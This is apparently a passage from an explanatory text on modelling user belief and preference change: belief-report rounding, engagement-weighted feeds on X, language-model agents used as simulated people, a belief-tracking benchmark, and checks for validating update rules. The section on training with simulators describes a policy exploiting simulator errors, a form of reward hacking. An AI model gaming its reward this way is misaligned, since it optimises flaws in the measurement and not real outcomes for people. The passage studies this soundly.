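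Rounding alone can produce both unchanged reports and large movements, so it would be a mistake to conclude that people update almost perfectly once they update at all. Suppose someone follows Bayes' rule exactly but rounds the belief they report to the nearest 10%. After the wrong answer above, their belief falls from 70% to 64% and they report 60%, which exaggerates the change. If their initial belief had counted for 20 observations, it would have fallen only to 67% and they would still have reported 70%.

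Biswas and colleagues say that their data can't separate real inertia from rounding, tiredness or carelessness. They do rule out the possibility that people who never changed their ratings had little reason to. These people saw results about as surprising as those everyone else saw, and their final ratings were further from the AI's true accuracy (an average error of 30 points, compared with 21).

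A run of similar results would help separate the explanations. After five wrong answers in a row, the belief that started at 70% should have fallen to 47%. A person who rounds would report 50%, while one who hasn't learned would still report 70%. Paying for accurate reports would also help, since it gives people a reason to move the slider.

### Angry replies on X

Reports at least aim to describe a person's state. A platform usually has to infer that state from behaviour, and its observation rule can be wrong. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X. Participants answered a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and installed a browser extension that collected their feeds. A language model rated the values expressed in each post, so the researchers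 could compare users' own values with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and with the values the algorithm favoured when it chose among these posts.

| Compared with users' stated values | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they followed | 0.30 |
| Posts the algorithm favoured | −0.15 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 (Democrats), 0.22 (Republicans) |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 (Democrats), 0.28 (Republicans) |
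| Posts they replied to | −0.07 (Democrats), 0.06 (Republicans) |

People followed, liked and reposted content that matched their values, but their replies had little relation to those values. Epstein and colleagues cite X's published code, which gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. They suggest that users reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm counts these replies as interest and shows them more such posts.

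This could happen even to someone whose tastes never change. Suppose a user likes 10% of agreeable posts and replies to 1% of them, and likes 1% of infuriating posts and replies to 3%. If a reply counts as much as a like, agreeable posts score 0.11 and infuriating ones 0.04. If a reply counts 27 times as much, the scores are 0.37 and 0.82. Infuriating posts score higher whenever a reply counts more than 4.5 times as much as a like.

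In the interaction model, g is the rule linking the user's state to their behaviour. The algorithm assumes that g makes replies more likely the more the user likes a post. In the example, dislike also makes replies more likely, so the algorithm's estimate z is wrong, although the user's taste x has not changed. Total replies to infuriating posts rise as these posts fill the feed, and an analyst who looked only at the total could mistake this for a growing taste for conflict. The reply rate for infuriating posts stays at 3%, which would reveal the mistake.

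Epstein and colleagues collected feeds once and recorded behaviour for the following 24 hours, so they did not observe this loop over time or show that replying to a post brought more like it. They call for a causal test. The study also recorded few replies. Its analysis of participants' own behaviour used 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and about 7% of such actions were replies, which suggests roughly 65. The mismatch between users' values and the algorithm's choices is better established, because a second study largely reproduced it, though with a slightly positive correlation for Republicans.

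In the paper, users were more likely to like and repost content they agreed with. Only Democrats' replies correlated negatively with agreement, and the correlation was weak. The university's own account, Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), overstates these results by reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

Other evidence suggests that engagement is a poor measure of what users want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that Twitter users only slightly preferred the posts its engagement algorithm chose to those in a chronological feed. They were less likely to prefer the political posts it chose. Yet in Twitter's internal tests, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the platform. Asking users directly would correct part of the error, but stated values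 are also an imperfect guide, since someone who values tradition may still want to read its critics.

### Simulated people

Researchers may want to use language models in place of human participants because they are cheap and do not tire, but the models are useful for testing an update rule only if their answers change as people's opinions do. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) tests how much simulated opinion change depends on which language model is used. Ten agents, all running on the same language model, discussed subsidies for electric cars over 20 rounds and answered a fixed questionnaire after each round. In a control condition, they answered the same questions without discussion.

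Opinions ran from −1 to 1, and their standard deviation was 0.47 at the start. The table shows the standard deviation after 20 rounds.

| Language model | Without discussion | With discussion | Effect of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | −0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 | −0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | +0.09 |

Opinions moved closer together with discussion in all four cases, but for the two Claude models this can't be attributed to discussion. In the control condition, where agents only answered the questionnaire, Opus 5's agents converged just as much and Sonnet 5's converged more.

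The best-fitting update rule also depended on the language model. Averaging with a pull towards the initial opinion, as in Rossi and colleagues' news reader, best fitted three of the six models. A rule that pushes opinions towards the extremes best fitted one of the others. Whether a researcher accepts the averaging rule could therefore depend on which language model they use. The order of the models was similar on a second topic, which suggests that these are stable features of each model. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show which model, if any, resembles people.

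Benchmarks of changing users don't settle this either. Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, compiled 2,400 sequences of 10 to 50 conversations in which a user's beliefs stay the same, respond to evidence, contradict earlier statements or face pressure to drift. The benchmark tests whether an assistant keeps track of these beliefs. The assistants that personalised most were poor at resisting drift, while those that stuck most closely to facts missed legitimate changes of mind. But a schedule set by the designers determines when the user's beliefs change, and a language model wrote 60% of the sequences. The benchmark therefore measures the quality of the algorithm's estimate z, and says little about how people's beliefs respond to an assistant. (The assistants tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also several generations old.)

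Using simulated people to train a policy is riskier than using them to test one. Training favours whatever earns the most reward in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. Suppose 100 policies are equally good for real people, and the simulator's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The policy that looks best will, on average, seem about 2.5 units better than it is. With 10,000 policies, the average overestimate rises to about 3.9, so a more thorough search makes the problem worse.

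The subsidy discussions give a possible example of such an error. A policy trained to reduce disagreement among Opus 5's agents could learn to simply keep asking them the same questions, because that lowers the standard deviation from 0.47 to 0.14. The same policy would raise it to 0.60 among GPT-4.1's agents, and its effect on people is unknown. Testing a trained policy on agents run by a different language model is an easy way to catch some of these failures. A policy that fails this test has probably exploited the simulator it was trained on, but passing doesn't show that it would work on people, because language models can share the same errors.

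### Four checks, in order

The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most work, and a model that fails one usually isn't worth taking to the next.

In **parameter recovery**, the modeller picks parameter values, generates artificial data from the model and fits the model to those data. If the fit doesn't return roughly the original values, fitting real data of the same kind will be uninformative. The same method can test whether the data are sufficient to distinguish between models. Biswas and colleagues simulated ten-round belief histories from seven models and checked how often the fitting procedure picked the model that had generated them. It picked the right model 60% of the time for a person who never updates, 48% for one who updates only after enough evidence, and 40% for one who reacts differently to good and bad news. For the other four models the rate was between 4% and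 16%, little or no better than guessing. Ten rounds are therefore too few to diagnose how an individual learns, and the researchers treat their labels only as descriptions.

**Prediction of held-out people.** The modeller fits the model to some people and predicts the behaviour of others. Leaving out random rounds is an easier test, because the model has been fitted to each person's other rounds. The modeller should also compare the model with a trivial rule. In Biswas and colleagues' data, predicting that a report won't change is exactly right two thirds of the time, so a learning model that is right 60% of the time is less accurate than that rule. The people left out should include different kinds of user. A model of comics readers fitted only to occasional readers would predict the wrong direction for the effect of variety on daily readers.

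**Prediction under a changed policy.** A model can predict new people's behaviour well and still be wrong about its causes. All three explanations of the chess clicks would pass the previous check if the new viewers had the same recommender, but their predictions for a random week differ by a factor of three. The modeller should write down the prediction before the policy changes, so that nobody can adjust the model to fit the result. Chasnov and colleagues come close to this standard in their experiments, because they derived a different outcome for each learning method from the same costs.

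On social media, this check requires control over what people see. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a field experiment that reordered posts in people's feeds on X and measured how they felt about the other party. It also notes that earlier experiments with feeds, such as showing people more content from the other side, had conflicting effects on polarisation. The averaging rule and the rule in which disliked content repels people predict opposite effects from this exposure, so the modeller should test both on the users in question.

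**Sensitivity of the conclusion to the update rule.** Several models may pass the first three checks, especially when the third is only partly feasible. The modeller should then work out the recommended action under each. Suppose the platform is considering replacing a random ten of the viewer's 20 weekly chess videos with ten documentaries, three of which the viewer would enjoy.

| Explanation of the chess clicks | Enjoyable chess videos lost | Net change |
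|---|---|---|
| Taste moved, judged by the viewer's present taste | 6 | −3 |
| Taste moved, judged by the viewer's original taste | 2 | +1 |
| Fixed taste found | 6 | −3 |
| Steering | 2 | +1 |

The change helps if the viewer was steering the algorithm and hurts if the algorithm had found a fixed taste. If the viewer's taste moved, whether the change helps depends on the welfare standard, which data cannot settle. Whether the viewer was steering or had a fixed taste is a factual question, and the platform can answer it by showing randomly chosen chess videos for a week before it changes anything.
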